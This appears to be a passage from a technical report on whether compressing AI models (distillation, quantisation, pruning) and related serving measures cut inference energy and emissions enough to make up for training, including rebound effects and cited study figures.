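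In *Carbon-Taxed Transformers*, Alam, Roy and colleagues (2026) compared compressed classifiers and code generators for software engineering. For each, they searched for a smaller design, pruned it, quantised it and then distilled a teacher model into it. Emissions from inference fell by up to 81%. The compressed classifiers kept around 98% of their accuracy at spotting duplicated code, but the compressed code generators kept at most 68% of their teachers' success at writing programs that worked first time.

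If the full 81% saving applied to a code generator that succeeded 68% as often as the larger model, emissions per working program would fall by 72%. The 72% figure covers only programs the small model can write. Any program it never gets right needs the larger model as well.

### Energy per solved task

A distilled model can lose its energy advantage by writing longer answers. Chung and colleagues found that problem solving took 25 times as much energy per response as ordinary chat, partly because the answers were longer and partly because fewer requests can be processed at once when answers are long. A small model that has learned to reason at length may therefore use more energy per question than a larger model that answers directly.

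Yang and Armour tested 86 open models, including the R1 students, under a heavy load. Among those that solved at least 80% of a set of competition maths problems, GPU energy per correct answer ranged from 1.5 to 50 Wh. The model that used the least had 117 billion parameters, about 5 billion of them active. Across all the tests, the number of active parameters predicted energy only weakly. The number of tokens written was a better predictor, but ranking models by tokens alone still put 18 to 24% of pairs in the wrong order.

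Repeated attempts can also use up the saving. When Kashaniyan and Jannesari had their 1.5-billion-parameter model attempt each maths problem eight times, accuracy improved, but energy per correct answer rose by about 20%, from 0.32 to 0.39 Wh. This happened even though the GPU generated all eight attempts at the same time.

Agents make reliability matter more, because one wrong step can spoil the whole task. Siraj and Barbati (2026), in *When Is Smaller Greener?*, charge the energy of failed attempts to the completed tasks, as Abkin and colleagues did. If every step has the same chance of success and the agent starts again after a failure:

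*energy per completed task = steps × energy per step ÷ (chance of success per step)^steps*

Suppose a small model gets 95% of steps right and a large one 99%, and the small model uses a tenth of the energy per step. Over 20 steps, the small model completes 36% of attempts and the large one 82%, so the small model's advantage in energy per completed task shrinks from tenfold to about fourfold. The two models use the same energy per completed task at about 56 steps, and the large one uses less on longer tasks.

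Siraj and Barbati tested 15 models on a consumer GPU, using tasks in which an agent either kept a running total of an order or changed customer accounts by calling software tools. Meta made two of the models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, which was also tested, and training the results partly on the outputs of larger Llama models. The table gives GPU energy per completed task.

| Task | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
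|---|---|---|---|
| Order total, 20 steps | None completed | 0.4 kJ | 0.9 kJ |
| Order total, 50 steps | None completed | 1.8 kJ | 2.5 kJ |
| Tool calls, 10 steps | 0.7 kJ | 0.3 kJ | 0.6 kJ |
| Tool calls, 20 steps | None completed | 3.7 kJ | 2.3 kJ |

The 3B model used about half as much energy per step as the 8B model and kept that advantage on short tasks. On 20-step tool tasks, it used 60% more energy per completed task. This comparison is uncertain because only a few of the 3B model's 15 runs succeeded, and the formula predicts that the 3B model starts to use more energy than the 8B model nearer 29 steps. The 1B model used the least energy per step but failed too often to save energy on tasks of ten or more steps.

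Other models in the test differed even more. On 20-step order totals, Llama 3.2 3B used about a tenth of the energy of a 27-billion-parameter model. At 100 steps, Qwen3 1.7B used 39 kJ per completed task, while Qwen3 8B used 10.4 kJ. On the tool tasks, the 27-billion-parameter model became the most efficient at 50 to 60 steps. The tasks were artificial and the agents couldn't correct their errors, so in real use the point where a larger model starts to use less energy may come at a higher step count. A developer can estimate that point by measuring how often each model gets a step right.

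The calculation also assumes that a failed attempt does no harm, but an agent that issues refunds can't always undo a mistake and start again. When Siraj and Barbati required a 90% chance of finishing on the first attempt, the 3B model qualified only for order tasks of up to 9 steps, and the 27B model for order tasks of up to 230. No model met that requirement on tool tasks of more than about 9 steps.

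## How does compression compare with other ways of cutting inference emissions?

Operators can cut inference emissions without compressing the model, by keeping their chips busier, sending easy requests to small models, buying newer hardware or using cleaner electricity. Some of these measures can save far more than the 10 to 30% that 8-bit quantisation usually saves on a busy server. But most of the largest published savings are measured against a wasteful baseline, so an operator who already runs an efficient service can't expect to save as much.

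### Keeping the chip busy

Batching saves energy because requests share each read of the model's weights. Adolf (2026) estimates in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* that reading the 4-bit weights of a 70-billion-parameter model from the type of memory in data-centre GPUs takes about 1.1 joules per token. If 32 users share each read, this falls to about 0.03 joules per token.

In the simplest form of batching, the server pads short prompts to the length of the longest, and the chip processes the padding too. Delavande and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B used the least energy per real prompt token in batches of two requests, and nearly 25% more in batches of 16. Continuous batching avoids most of this waste by letting requests join and leave the batch after every token.

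Delavande and colleagues then sent 10,000 requests to a server that uses continuous batching. Each request used 0.0096 watt-hours (Wh) on average, 12.5 times less than the 0.12 Wh used when ordinary software handled requests one at a time. When requests arrived exactly 500 milliseconds apart, the average fell to 0.0011 Wh, about a hundredth of the one-at-a-time figure.

The 12.5-fold saving reflects an inefficient baseline as much as the benefit of batching. A model almost nine times as large used only 0.04 to 0.05 Wh per answer when measured under conditions closer to a commercial service. A researcher or small company could save a lot of energy by switching to proper serving software, but large providers made that change long ago.

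The hundredfold saving is hard to believe. Delavande and colleagues report that the GPU draws about 120 watts when idle, or 0.017 Wh every half second. That is 15 times the energy they report for each request, so their figure seems to leave out idle power. Spacing requests evenly may still help, but few services can control when people ask questions.

Operators can also schedule the work within each request. Oviedo and colleagues collected published results for several such methods:

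- Running prefill and decode on separate chips raised throughput by 1.4 to 2.3 times.
- Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together, made answers two to three times as fast.
- Adjusting servers to the response times that users need cut energy by more than half.

Only the last of these measures energy. A chip that works faster may also draw more power, so the energy savings from the other two are probably smaller than the gains in speed.

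### Smaller models and routing

Some tasks don't need a large general-purpose model. *ADAPT* (2026) tested models on choosing which of 14 services should handle a request. An 8-billion-parameter reranker, which scores the options without writing an answer, used about a thirtieth of the energy of a 32-billion-parameter language model and was about 4 percentage points less accurate. Some retrieval models used less energy and were more accurate than the smallest language models tested.

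Routing extends this idea to services that receive a mixture of easy and hard requests. In one common design, a small model answers first and passes the request to a large one if its confidence is low. The energy per request is then:

*energy = small model's energy + share escalated × large model's energy*

If the small model uses a tenth of the large one's energy per request and escalates 30% of requests, routing uses 60% less energy than sending everything to the large model. If the small model uses half the large one's energy and escalates 50%, routing saves nothing.

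*Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) tested routing in three model families, with a small model escalating some requests to a large one. At a low escalation rate, routing saved 26 to 63% of the energy that the large model would have used alone. When the small model escalated half the requests, the saving fell to 3% for Qwen, and Llama used 0.5% more energy than without routing. Gemma still saved 37%, but its large model ran in 32-bit numbers and its small one in 16-bit, which inflated the large model's energy use.

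A router can avoid running two models by choosing one before any model answers. *Measured Joules, Learned Routes* (2026) trains a small language model to make this choice using records of each model's correctness, speed and measured GPU energy. Many routers rely on price or model size instead, but neither reliably predicts energy use.

Routing also lets a service turn off reasoning when a question doesn't need it. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that this can cut energy per query by a factor of five or more, because the answers are shorter. But the IEA notes that competition and users' expectations push companies to deploy more capable models than their tasks require.

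### Models that use only some of their parameters

A mixture-of-experts model divides part of each layer into blocks called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. Chung and colleagues compared two Qwen 3 models on B200 GPUs. The ordinary ("dense") model, with 32 billion parameters, used 3.56 times as much energy per token as the mixture-of-experts model, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token.

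The saving is much smaller than the tenfold difference in active parameters, partly because the chip must still hold the whole model in memory. A larger version with 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active, used more energy per token than the 32-billion-parameter dense model because it needed more GPUs.

*The qs Inequality* (2026) explains why mixture-of-experts models gain less from batching than dense models. Suppose a server processes 256 tokens together and the model sends each one to 4 of its 64 experts. Each expert then handles 16 tokens on average, so each read of its weights serves 16 tokens, compared with 256 in a dense model. Matching the dense model would take a larger batch, but every expert must stay in memory, which leaves less room for the key-value cache and therefore for more requests.

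Mixture-of-experts models may save no energy on small devices. *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* (2026) compared OLMoE, which has 6.9 billion parameters with 1.3 billion active, with a dense Llama model of 1 billion. On a small Nvidia Jetson computer, OLMoE used 2.1 times as much energy per token. The paper concludes that energy use on such devices follows total parameters, but OLMoE has almost seven times as many total parameters as the Llama model and about 1.3 times as many active ones, so the measured difference falls between the two ratios.

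### Shortening the prompt

Prompt compression removes words from the input and leaves the model unchanged. On a server this usually saves little unless the prompt is very long. In Krupp and colleagues' example of a 200,000-token prompt with a 500-token answer, halving the prompt would save at least 40% of the energy. *How Do Prompt Variations Affect Energy Consumption in On-Device LLMs?* (2026) found that most models on phones used more energy to read a token than to write one, so shorter prompts should help more there.

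Shortening a prompt can also make the answer longer. In *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference*, Johnson (2026) cut prompts to 70, 50 and 30% of their length and sent them to commercial models. The table shows the estimated change in energy use for the two models compared in detail.

| Share of prompt kept | Tests passed | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 26% | – | – |
| 70% | 1.5% | +257% | +2.4% |
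| 50% | 0.1% | +753% | −26% |
| 30% | 0.2% | +2,140% | +22% |

When only 30% of the prompt was kept, DeepSeek's average answer grew from 21 to 798 tokens. GPT-4o-mini's answers stayed short, so its energy use changed much less.

The energy figures are weak. Johnson couldn't measure energy use on the companies' servers, so he or she estimated it from token counts and model size. These estimates were off by an average of about 35% for two small open models. The reported figures also don't match the paper's own formula, which gives about 14 joules for a 20-token answer from a model with only 1 billion parameters. The paper reports 0.0066 joules for GPT-4o-mini, about 2,000 times less. The relative changes are more useful because they mostly reflect answer length, which Johnson could measure.

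The method of shortening explains much of the result. In a follow-up study, *Compression Method Matters*, Johnson (2026) reports that the experiments kept only the first words of each prompt. In one set of programming problems, the prompts begin with a general instruction and describe the task later, so the cut removed the task, and DeepSeek's answers became 56 times as long. In another set, where the important details come first, its answers became five times as long.

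Neither study tested software that chooses which words to keep, so they don't show that careful prompt compression fails. But the follow-up also reports direct measurements of a small model on one GPU, where using 17.4% fewer tokens saved only 4.8% of the energy. Estimating the energy saving from the number of tokens removed therefore overstates it, even when the answers don't get longer.

### Chips, buildings and electricity

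Newer chips do more work for the same electricity. The IEA puts the improvement for leading AI processors at 30 to 40% a year, which would halve the energy per calculation every two to two and a half years, though it reports that progress is slowing. According to Oviedo and colleagues, the B200 produced 2.8 to 3.4 times as many tokens per chip as the H100 in one industry benchmark, but it also draws more power. Its computing performance per watt is 47 to 82% higher.

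Replacing a chip early also causes manufacturing emissions. Suppose a new GPU does the work of an H100 with a third less energy, and making it emits 463 kg, the figure Morrison and colleagues used. An H100 running all year uses about 9,600 kilowatt-hours (kWh), including its share of the server and building. At 345 g per kWh, the average for Google's grids, the replacement would offset its manufacturing emissions in about five months. At France's 22 g, it would take more than six years. New chips usually do more work than the ones they replace, which shortens both periods.

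Lowering a data centre's PUE from 1.6 to 1.2 cuts total energy use by a quarter, but the IEA points out that cooling design and location largely fix PUE when the site is built. Operators with efficient sites have little left to gain, since removing all remaining overhead at Google's average of 1.09 would save only 8%.

Cleaner electricity cuts carbon without saving energy. Moving a prompt from Google's average grid to France's would cut its operational emissions about 16-fold, more than most software changes would. The real saving could be smaller if a gas plant meets the extra demand.

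An operator can also move work to hours when the grid is cleaner, as Johnson notes Google does for flexible computing. This suits overnight document processing or generating training data, but not chatbots, whose users expect prompt answers.

### Running a model at home

A home computer usually serves one person, so it gets little benefit from batching. Adolf divided the peak power of Apple's M5 Ultra computer by its speed when running a 27-billion-parameter model in 16-bit, which gives at most 15 joules per token. A 500-token answer would then use about 2 Wh, around six times OpenAI's average for a ChatGPT query. Adolf expects 4-bit weights to use three to four times less energy, which would reduce this to 0.5 to 0.7 Wh.

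*Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) found a similar gap. Large open models on a Mac Studio used 5.9 to 10.3 Wh per query, against 1.6 Wh for commercial models in the cloud. The cloud figure is one estimate, taken from other studies and applied to all three commercial models, so the comparison shows only the likely scale of the difference.

The gap is smaller when the same model runs on both kinds of chip. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) found that a data-centre B200 scored 1.6 to 2.3 times as high as Apple's M4 Max on a measure of accuracy per joule.

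An answer that uses less energy can emit more carbon, depending on where it is generated. A 2 Wh answer on a computer in France emits about 0.04 g, while a 0.34 Wh answer from a large US data centre at 560 g per kWh emits 0.19 g. Running the same request in a French data centre would emit less than either.

### What the gains add up to

Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by Google's median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. They break down the change as follows:

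| Cause | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Improvements to the models | 23 times |
| Better use of the machines | 1.4 times |
| Total energy per prompt | 33 times |
| Lower carbon intensity, counting clean power purchases | 1.4 times |
| Total emissions per prompt, including hardware | 44 times |

The model improvements include mixture-of-experts designs, quantisation and distillation, but Google doesn't say how much each saved, so outsiders can't use the 33-fold fall as a measure of compression. If emissions were calculated from the average carbon intensity of Google's local grids, which fell by only 6%, emissions per prompt would have fallen about 35-fold.

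The fall also depends on how Google calculates its median. A 33-fold reduction to 0.24 Wh implies that the median prompt used about 8 Wh a year earlier, more than 20 times OpenAI's later average for ChatGPT. Because Google's median comes from a single model, a modest change in the mix of models can change it greatly. If one model uses 0.24 Wh per prompt and another uses 2 Wh, raising the first model's share of prompts from 45% to 55% lowers the reported median from 2 to 0.24 Wh but the mean by only 15%. Some of Google's reduction may come from such a shift.

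Oviedo and colleagues estimated how much further improvements could reduce the energy use of models with more than 200 billion parameters. They grouped the measures into three categories and took a range of improvement for each from published results. The third column shows how using only the measures in that category would change the energy use of their median query, which is 0.31 Wh.

| Category | Possible reduction in energy | Median query |
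|---|---|---|
| Hardware and data centre | 1.5 to 2.5 times | 0.16 Wh |
| Serving and routing | 1.5 to 5 times | 0.11 Wh |
| Model design and compression | 1.5 to 10 times | 0.08 Wh |

Oviedo and colleagues estimate that the measures combined would cut emissions about 8-fold in a cautious case (1.5 × 2 × 2.5) and 20-fold in an optimistic one (2 × 2.5 × 4). They don't multiply the top of each range, which would give a 125-fold reduction, because the measures overlap and operators must trade some off against others.

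The range of 8 to 20 is a reasonable forecast, but the evidence for its largest part, distillation, is thin. Oviedo and colleagues credit distillation with a five- to tenfold saving and cite Google's study, which gives no separate figure for it. Many of the other inputs are speed gains rather than measured energy savings. Mytton adds in *Energy use of AI inference* that the gains depend on models keeping their quality.

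### Which gains multiply and which overlap

When measures change different terms of the carbon formula, their reduction factors multiply. If a new chip cuts computing energy by a factor of 1.5, a more efficient building lowers PUE from 1.6 to 1.2, and the grid's carbon intensity halves, operational emissions fall by a factor of four (1.5 × 1.33 × 2).

When two measures avoid some of the same work, they save less together than their separate savings suggest. Suppose a large model uses 1 Wh per request and a small one uses 0.2 Wh. If the small model tries every request first and passes 30% on to the large one, average energy falls by half, to 0.5 Wh. Distilling the large model into one that uses half as much energy would also halve the average if used without routing. Together, the two measures would bring it to 0.35 Wh, a reduction of 2.9 times instead of four, because routing leaves the large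 model with fewer requests on which distillation can save energy.

Some measures make each other more effective. Large batches make FP8 quantisation worthwhile, and quantisation and distillation free memory for larger batches. Elsworth and colleagues report that Google's smaller models can process larger batches and still answer quickly enough.

### When compression is the best choice

Compression ranks behind good batching for anyone whose chips are underused. For carbon alone, it also ranks behind moving work to a much cleaner grid. On a busy server, the three forms of compression differ widely:

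- Distillation can save the most, since it replaces a large model with a small one. But an existing small model may do the job just as well, with no training. Lambert and Luccioni's students often did better without a teacher.
- Quantisation to 8 bits saves less, but it needs no new hardware and works alongside almost every other measure. It's a sensible next step for an operator who has already filled the batches and still runs models in 16-bit.
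- Pruning comes last, because few researchers have measured its energy savings and the structured kind usually needs retraining.

Four-bit weights are most useful where memory is scarce. They also suit a computer or phone that serves one person, where batching is unavailable.

On a very clean grid, compression does little to cut operational emissions, so its main benefit is letting operators serve the same requests with fewer chips.

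## Can compression make up for the carbon cost of training?

Compression can save as much energy as a model's training used, but only if people use the model very heavily. For a service as busy as ChatGPT was in mid-2025, saving that much could take a few months. At 10 million queries a day it would take decades, longer than any developer keeps a model. Even savings that large don't cancel the training emissions, because the savings are measured against a less efficient service that nobody ran. Cheaper queries also encourage people to send more, and AI's total electricity use has kept rising while the energy per task has fallen.

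### How many queries it takes

A compressed model saves a little energy on every query it answers. A 10% saving on a 0.34 Wh query is 0.034 Wh. Over two trillion queries, which ChatGPT would receive in about 26 months at its mid-2025 rate, that adds up to 68,000 megawatt-hours (MWh). This is more than the final training run of a frontier model uses in an example from Bashir and colleagues, which is about 45,000 MWh.

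T and c again stand for the emissions of training and of one query, here before compression. Let s be the fraction of c that compression saves, and K the one-time emissions of compressing the model. After N queries the savings are N·s·c, so compression has repaid its own emissions after:

*K ÷ (s·c) queries*

It has saved enough to match training as well after:

*(T + K) ÷ (s·c) queries*

The same formulas work for energy. If T is 45,000 MWh, c is 0.34 Wh, s is 50% and K is negligible, the savings equal the energy used in training after about 265 billion queries (45 billion Wh ÷ 0.17 Wh), or 106 days at 2.5 billion queries a day.

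The energy used for compression, K, is usually negligible for a frontier model. Generating the training answers for DeepSeek's distilled models would have taken roughly 16,700 kWh, which is 0.04% of a 45,000 MWh training run. A service with ChatGPT's query volume would save that much in under an hour by using a compressed model. K is larger if the developer has to pretrain the smaller model from scratch. If that took 4,500 MWh, compression would save as much energy as it used after 26 billion queries, and would also make up for the original training after 291 billion.

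| Saving per query | Queries needed | At 2.5 billion a day | At 100 million a day | At 10 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,324 billion | 529 days | 36 years | 362 years |
| 30% | 441 billion | 176 days | 12 years | 121 years |
| 50% | 265 billion | 106 days | 7 years | 72 years |
| 90% | 147 billion | 59 days | 4 years | 40 years |

On a busy server, 8-bit quantisation typically saves 10 to 30%. Larger savings require a much smaller model that does the same work. At 2.5 billion queries a day, even a 10% saving would offset the emissions from training within 18 months, and GPT-4 was in use for about 25 months. At 100 million queries a day, a 90% saving would take four years to do so. Counting development as well as the final training run could multiply every figure in the table by about five.

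If the emissions from compression itself (K) are negligible, the number of queries needed to offset training is the break-even volume divided by s, the fraction of inference emissions saved. For a 10% saving to do this, the uncompressed model would have had to emit ten times as much in use as in training. Compression therefore can't offset training if the uncompressed model's inference emissions would never have equalled its training emissions. OLMo 2 7B, a small model, breaks even after about 21 billion requests on a fully busy GPU, so a 30% saving would offset its training after about 70 billion. At a million requests a day, that would take 191 years.

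Compression makes up for training sooner when each query uses more energy. If the average query took 3.91 Wh, the simulated figure for long reasoning answers, a 30% saving on 100 million queries a day would offset training in just over a year. But s has to be measured as the saving per completed task. In tests by Abkin and colleagues, 4-bit agents on a card with plenty of memory used more energy per completed task than the 16-bit originals, so s was negative and compression would never have made up for training.

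The number of queries needed to make up for training's carbon emissions depends on which grids power training and serving, though the number needed to make up for its energy use does not. If a developer trains on France's grid at 57 g per kWh and serves the model at the US average of 429 g, a 50% saving from compression matches the training emissions after 35 billion queries, or 14 days at ChatGPT's volume. With the grids swapped, it takes almost 2 trillion queries, or 26 months at the same volume.

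### What "offset" can mean

The table below follows the 50% example to the point where the savings match training, after 265 billion queries.

| Electricity (MWh) | Without compression | With compression |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 45,000 | 45,000 |
| Inference | 90,000 | 45,000 |
| Total | 135,000 | 90,000 |

At this point, the compressed model has used as much electricity in total, including training, as the uncompressed one would have used for inference alone. The training emissions are "offset" only in this sense. The company has still used 90,000 MWh, the training emissions are still in the atmosphere, and every further query adds more.

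The word "offset" comes from carbon markets, where a company pays for a reduction somewhere else and subtracts it from its own emissions. *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, 2025) describes two weaknesses of these offsets. It is hard to prove that the reduction wouldn't have happened without the buyer's money (additionality), and offsets rarely help the people who live where the emissions occur.

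Both weaknesses apply to compression. Operators have a strong commercial reason to compress their models, because compressed models need fewer chips. Google already serves Gemini with quantisation, and Mistral AI released Devstral Small 2 only in an 8-bit format. If a company would have served an 8-bit model anyway, quantisation saves nothing extra. The company can still report a large saving by comparing its service with a 16-bit version that it never planned to run. And if a developer trains a model with gas turbines in Memphis, efficient inference in another state does not help the people who live near the turbines.

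Several organisations may also claim the same saving. A developer publishes a compressed model, a cloud company runs it, and a customer pays to use it. If each reports the 45,000 MWh saving in the example, their claims will add up to 135,000 MWh, three times the actual saving. Open models make this harder to sort out, because their developers can't trace who runs them.

A fair comparison also requires both models to do the same work. Fernandez and colleagues explain that researchers begin a life cycle assessment by defining a functional unit, the amount of service each system must deliver. If the compressed model answers 265 billion queries with half the energy but gets more of them wrong, it hasn't delivered the same service.

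### When training belongs in the decision

Training emissions matter to a decision only if the decision can still change them. Suppose a company can choose between two existing models that do its work equally well. Model A took 45,000 MWh to train and uses 0.2 Wh per query, while model B took 1,000 MWh and uses 0.3 Wh. If each model's training energy is spread over 10 billion lifetime queries, the totals are 4.7 Wh per query for A and 0.4 Wh for B. A customer who compared those totals would choose B, although A uses a third less energy for every further query. The training energy has already been used whichever model the customer chooses, and the same is true when an operator decides whether to quantise an existing model.

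The emissions from training A have already happened, but large customers' payments help to fund the next model, so choosing A may encourage its developer to train a bigger successor. Nobody can calculate that effect for one customer, but it could matter for a government or company that buys billions of queries.

Before training begins, a developer can still avoid all of its emissions. A developer might consider training a new model only because it would answer the same queries with half the energy. The formula can then guide the decision, with the new model's training energy in place of T. If training takes 45,000 MWh and saves 0.17 Wh per query, the project saves no energy overall until the new model has answered 265 billion queries. If the developer would have trained a new model anyway to make it more capable, only the extra energy spent on making it efficient belongs in the calculation.

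Fernandez and colleagues' functional units reflect the same difference. A developer might assess a whole family of trained models, while a user might assess a batch of answered queries.

### How cheaper queries lead to more of them

The calculations so far assume that people send the same number of queries regardless of price. If efficiency makes queries cheaper and people send more, the extra queries use up part of the saving, which is called the rebound effect. If use grows enough to raise total energy use, it is called the Jevons paradox, after the English economist William Stanley Jevons. In *The Coal Question*, his 1865 book on Britain's coal consumption, he called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to expect economical use of fuel to reduce consumption (quoted in *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing*, 2024).

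*AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (2026) gives a formula for how much use must grow to cancel a saving: s ÷ (1 − s), where s is the fraction saved. A 10% saving disappears if use grows by 11%, a 30% saving if it grows by 43%, and a 50% saving if it doubles.

How much use grows depends on how strongly people respond to price, which economists measure as price elasticity. With an elasticity of 1, a 1% fall in price raises use by about 1%. Suppose compression halves both the energy and the chip time per query, and the provider halves its price:

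| Price elasticity | Change in number of queries | Total energy, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 50% |
| 0.5 | +41% | 71% |
| 1 | +100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | +183% | 141% |

Rebound also delays the point at which savings match training. If use grows by half, total energy falls by 25% instead of 50%, so a service that had 2.5 billion queries a day needs 212 days instead of 106 to save 45,000 MWh. If use doubles, total energy doesn't fall, so the savings never match training. People do benefit from the extra queries, but that doesn't reduce emissions.

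Compression is more likely than some other efficiency measures to cause rebound, where lower costs lead to more use. Electricity makes up only 4 to 7% of the cost of renting a GPU, so halving the power a chip draws would lower the cost of a query by about 3%. Even if each 1% drop in cost raised use by 1.5%, use would grow by only about 5%. Compression usually saves energy by shortening the time a query occupies the chip, which lowers nearly all of the cost, so use could grow more.

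A provider can also keep the saving as profit. If it halved its costs but cut its price by only a quarter, use would grow by 54% at an elasticity of 1.5 and total energy would fall by 23%. The provider might then spend the profit on more chips.

### How strongly do customers respond to price?

Token prices have fallen. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that OpenAI charged $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 in June 2020, and that by early 2026 Google charged $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model of comparable or better quality. That is a 600-fold fall in under six years. Prices halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class, and fell more slowly for the most expensive class.

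In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues estimated how demand for language models responds to price, with data from Microsoft's Azure cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models. They found short-run elasticities just above one and concluded that there was limited scope for the Jevons paradox.

An elasticity only slightly above one is enough to cancel the energy saved by compression. If compression halves the energy and price of each query, an elasticity of 1.1 means that use rises by a factor of 2.14 and total energy by about 7%. An elasticity close to one therefore weakens the claim that compression makes up for training almost as much as a much higher one would.

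The estimate is preliminary, and the long-run response could be weaker or stronger. If it includes customers who switched from a rival's model, it overstates how much total demand for tokens responds to price. But a short-run estimate can also miss much of the growth, because people need time to find new uses for cheaper tokens.

Customers may also spend the savings on better models. According to the abstract of a talk by Fradkin, published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025), the price per unit of intelligence fell while the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly flat. Many customers must have moved to more capable models instead of paying less for the old ones. Prices aren't a direct measure of energy use, but this pattern suggests that energy use per token has fallen much less than the figures for a fixed level of quality imply.

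*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that people often used models more for tasks that cost less per token. Programming and role-playing games dominated, and both cost the median price of $0.73 per million tokens or less. Questions about technology cost far more than any other category but were still common, so price isn't the only influence on use. The study didn't try to establish cause and effect.

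### Energy per task falls while the total rises

The IEA reports that energy per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, a rate it calls unprecedented in the history of energy. But electricity use by AI-focused data centres still grew by 50% in 2025. Use by all data centres grew by 17% that year, while global electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

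If both AI figures are right, AI-focused data centres did the equivalent of about 15 times the previous year's work. The number of users only tripled, so the rest would have to come from heavier use per person, harder tasks and training. The tenfold figure is probably too high for the whole industry. The IEA puts hardware gains at 30 to 40% a year, so software and smaller models would have to supply a further gain of at least sevenfold. The main production evidence for the tenfold figure is Google's 33-fold fall, which a change in the mix of models could have inflated.

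The IEA cites the Jevons paradox, arguing that lower costs and better tools are spreading AI use. It expects AI's total electricity use to rise in the near term despite further efficiency gains, but doesn't estimate how much of the rise comes from this rebound effect.

Luccioni and colleagues point to hardware sales as evidence of rebound. Nvidia shipped 3.7 million GPUs in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, even though each generation is more efficient. They distinguish this direct rebound from indirect rebound, in which efficiency in one product increases consumption of another. For example, Apple's AI features ran only on its newest iPhones at launch, which gave customers a reason to replace working phones.

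Rising sales don't show that efficiency caused the growth. *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* (2026) has the same problem. It cites the gains from quantisation alongside the electricity use of US AI servers, which was 53 to 76 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024 and could reach 165 to 326 TWh by 2028. It calls this pattern consistent with a rebound effect, but demand could also be growing for other reasons. Luccioni and colleagues acknowledge that the Jevons paradox oversimplifies the links between efficiency, economic growth and behaviour.

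Gujral, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Plateau That Never Comes*, propose five tests for companies' efficiency claims:

- Metric: does the claim describe a total or only an amount per query?
- Boundary: does it leave out hardware, water or other burdens?
- Reinvestment: does the company use the saving to expand?
- Burden shifting: has the impact moved to another place or stage of the life cycle?
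- Governance: does anything binding ensure that the total falls?

Under these tests, a company claiming that compression made up for a model's training must show more than many small savings. Gujral and colleagues found that the sustainability reports of Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and the data-centre owner Equinix emphasised efficiency and clean power while describing continued expansion, and none included a commitment to limit total demand. The governance test is very strict, since a company whose emissions fell for purely commercial reasons would fail it, but the other four are reasonable to apply to any offset claim.

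A tax could preserve some of the savings. Luccioni and colleagues note that policies that raise the price of a resource have limited some rebound effects. In the example above, a tax that returned the price of a query to its old level would preserve the full 50% saving. They add that proposals such as a carbon tax on data centres remain marginal in the field.

### Would the growth have happened anyway?

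Defenders of efficiency reply that AI use has grown mainly because the models became useful, and that this growth would have needed far more electricity without efficiency gains. Earlier data-centre growth supports them. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) reports that data centres' work grew by 340% while their energy use grew by 20 to 70%. Without efficiency gains, the same work would have needed 2.6 to 3.7 times as much energy. Luccioni and colleagues also cite the data-centre energy researchers Koomey and Masanet, who pointed out that alarming forecasts from the dot-com boom never came true.

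This reply depends on "the same work" being done with or without the efficiency gains. Some of that work happened only because efficiency made computing cheaper, so the saving compared with what would otherwise have happened is smaller.

No study has separated rebound from other causes of growth across the AI industry, but the elasticity estimate can give a rough idea of its share. The major model providers' revenue rose about fivefold in a year. At an elasticity of 1.1, a tenfold price cut would multiply use by about 12.6 but raise revenue by only 26%, because customers would pay a tenth as much for each token. Lower prices alone can't explain most of the fivefold rise, and new customers and more capable models are likelier explanations. This comparison is loose because the elasticity estimate is based on developers who pay per token, while much of the revenue comes from subscriptions.

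Efficiency and capability are also hard to separate. A reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens before each answer would have been too expensive for everyday use at 2020 prices. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that demand for such computing may have no natural limit, because a model can always reason for longer. On that view, even hardware ten times as efficient and software a thousand times as efficient would lead to deeper reasoning and larger deployments. This is a prediction, but the spread of reasoning models and agents since 2025 is consistent with it.

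### When chips and power are scarce

In 2026 many providers can't serve everyone who wants to buy, although the price examples assume they can. The IEA reports a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and expects the shortage to last at least until the end of 2027. It cites analysts who estimate that factories can make enough for at most 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year until then. Electrical transformers take two to three years to arrive, and a grid connection can take five to ten. *There's not enough AI*, by the investor Tunguz (2026), cites a *Fortune* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in July the company would spend $220 billion this year and still lack the capacity to meet demand.

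When customers are waiting for access, compression barely changes total electricity use in the short run. A fleet of 100,000 H100 GPUs that draw 1.1 kW each, including their share of the power for the server and building, uses about 964 gigawatt-hours if it runs all year. If compression lets each GPU answer twice as many queries, the operator can serve the waiting customers with the same fleet. Energy per query halves, but the fleet still uses about 964 gigawatt-hours, so none of the saving offsets the emissions from training.

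A developer that compresses its current model could use the freed chips to train the next one. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* argues that developers have mainly used more efficient hardware and algorithms to pursue better models with more computing, so these improvements have enabled the growth in training emissions more than they have restrained it.

The shortage of chips also weakens the argument that growth would have used more electricity without efficiency gains. As long as chip supply limits total computing, a less efficient industry would use about as much electricity but answer fewer queries.

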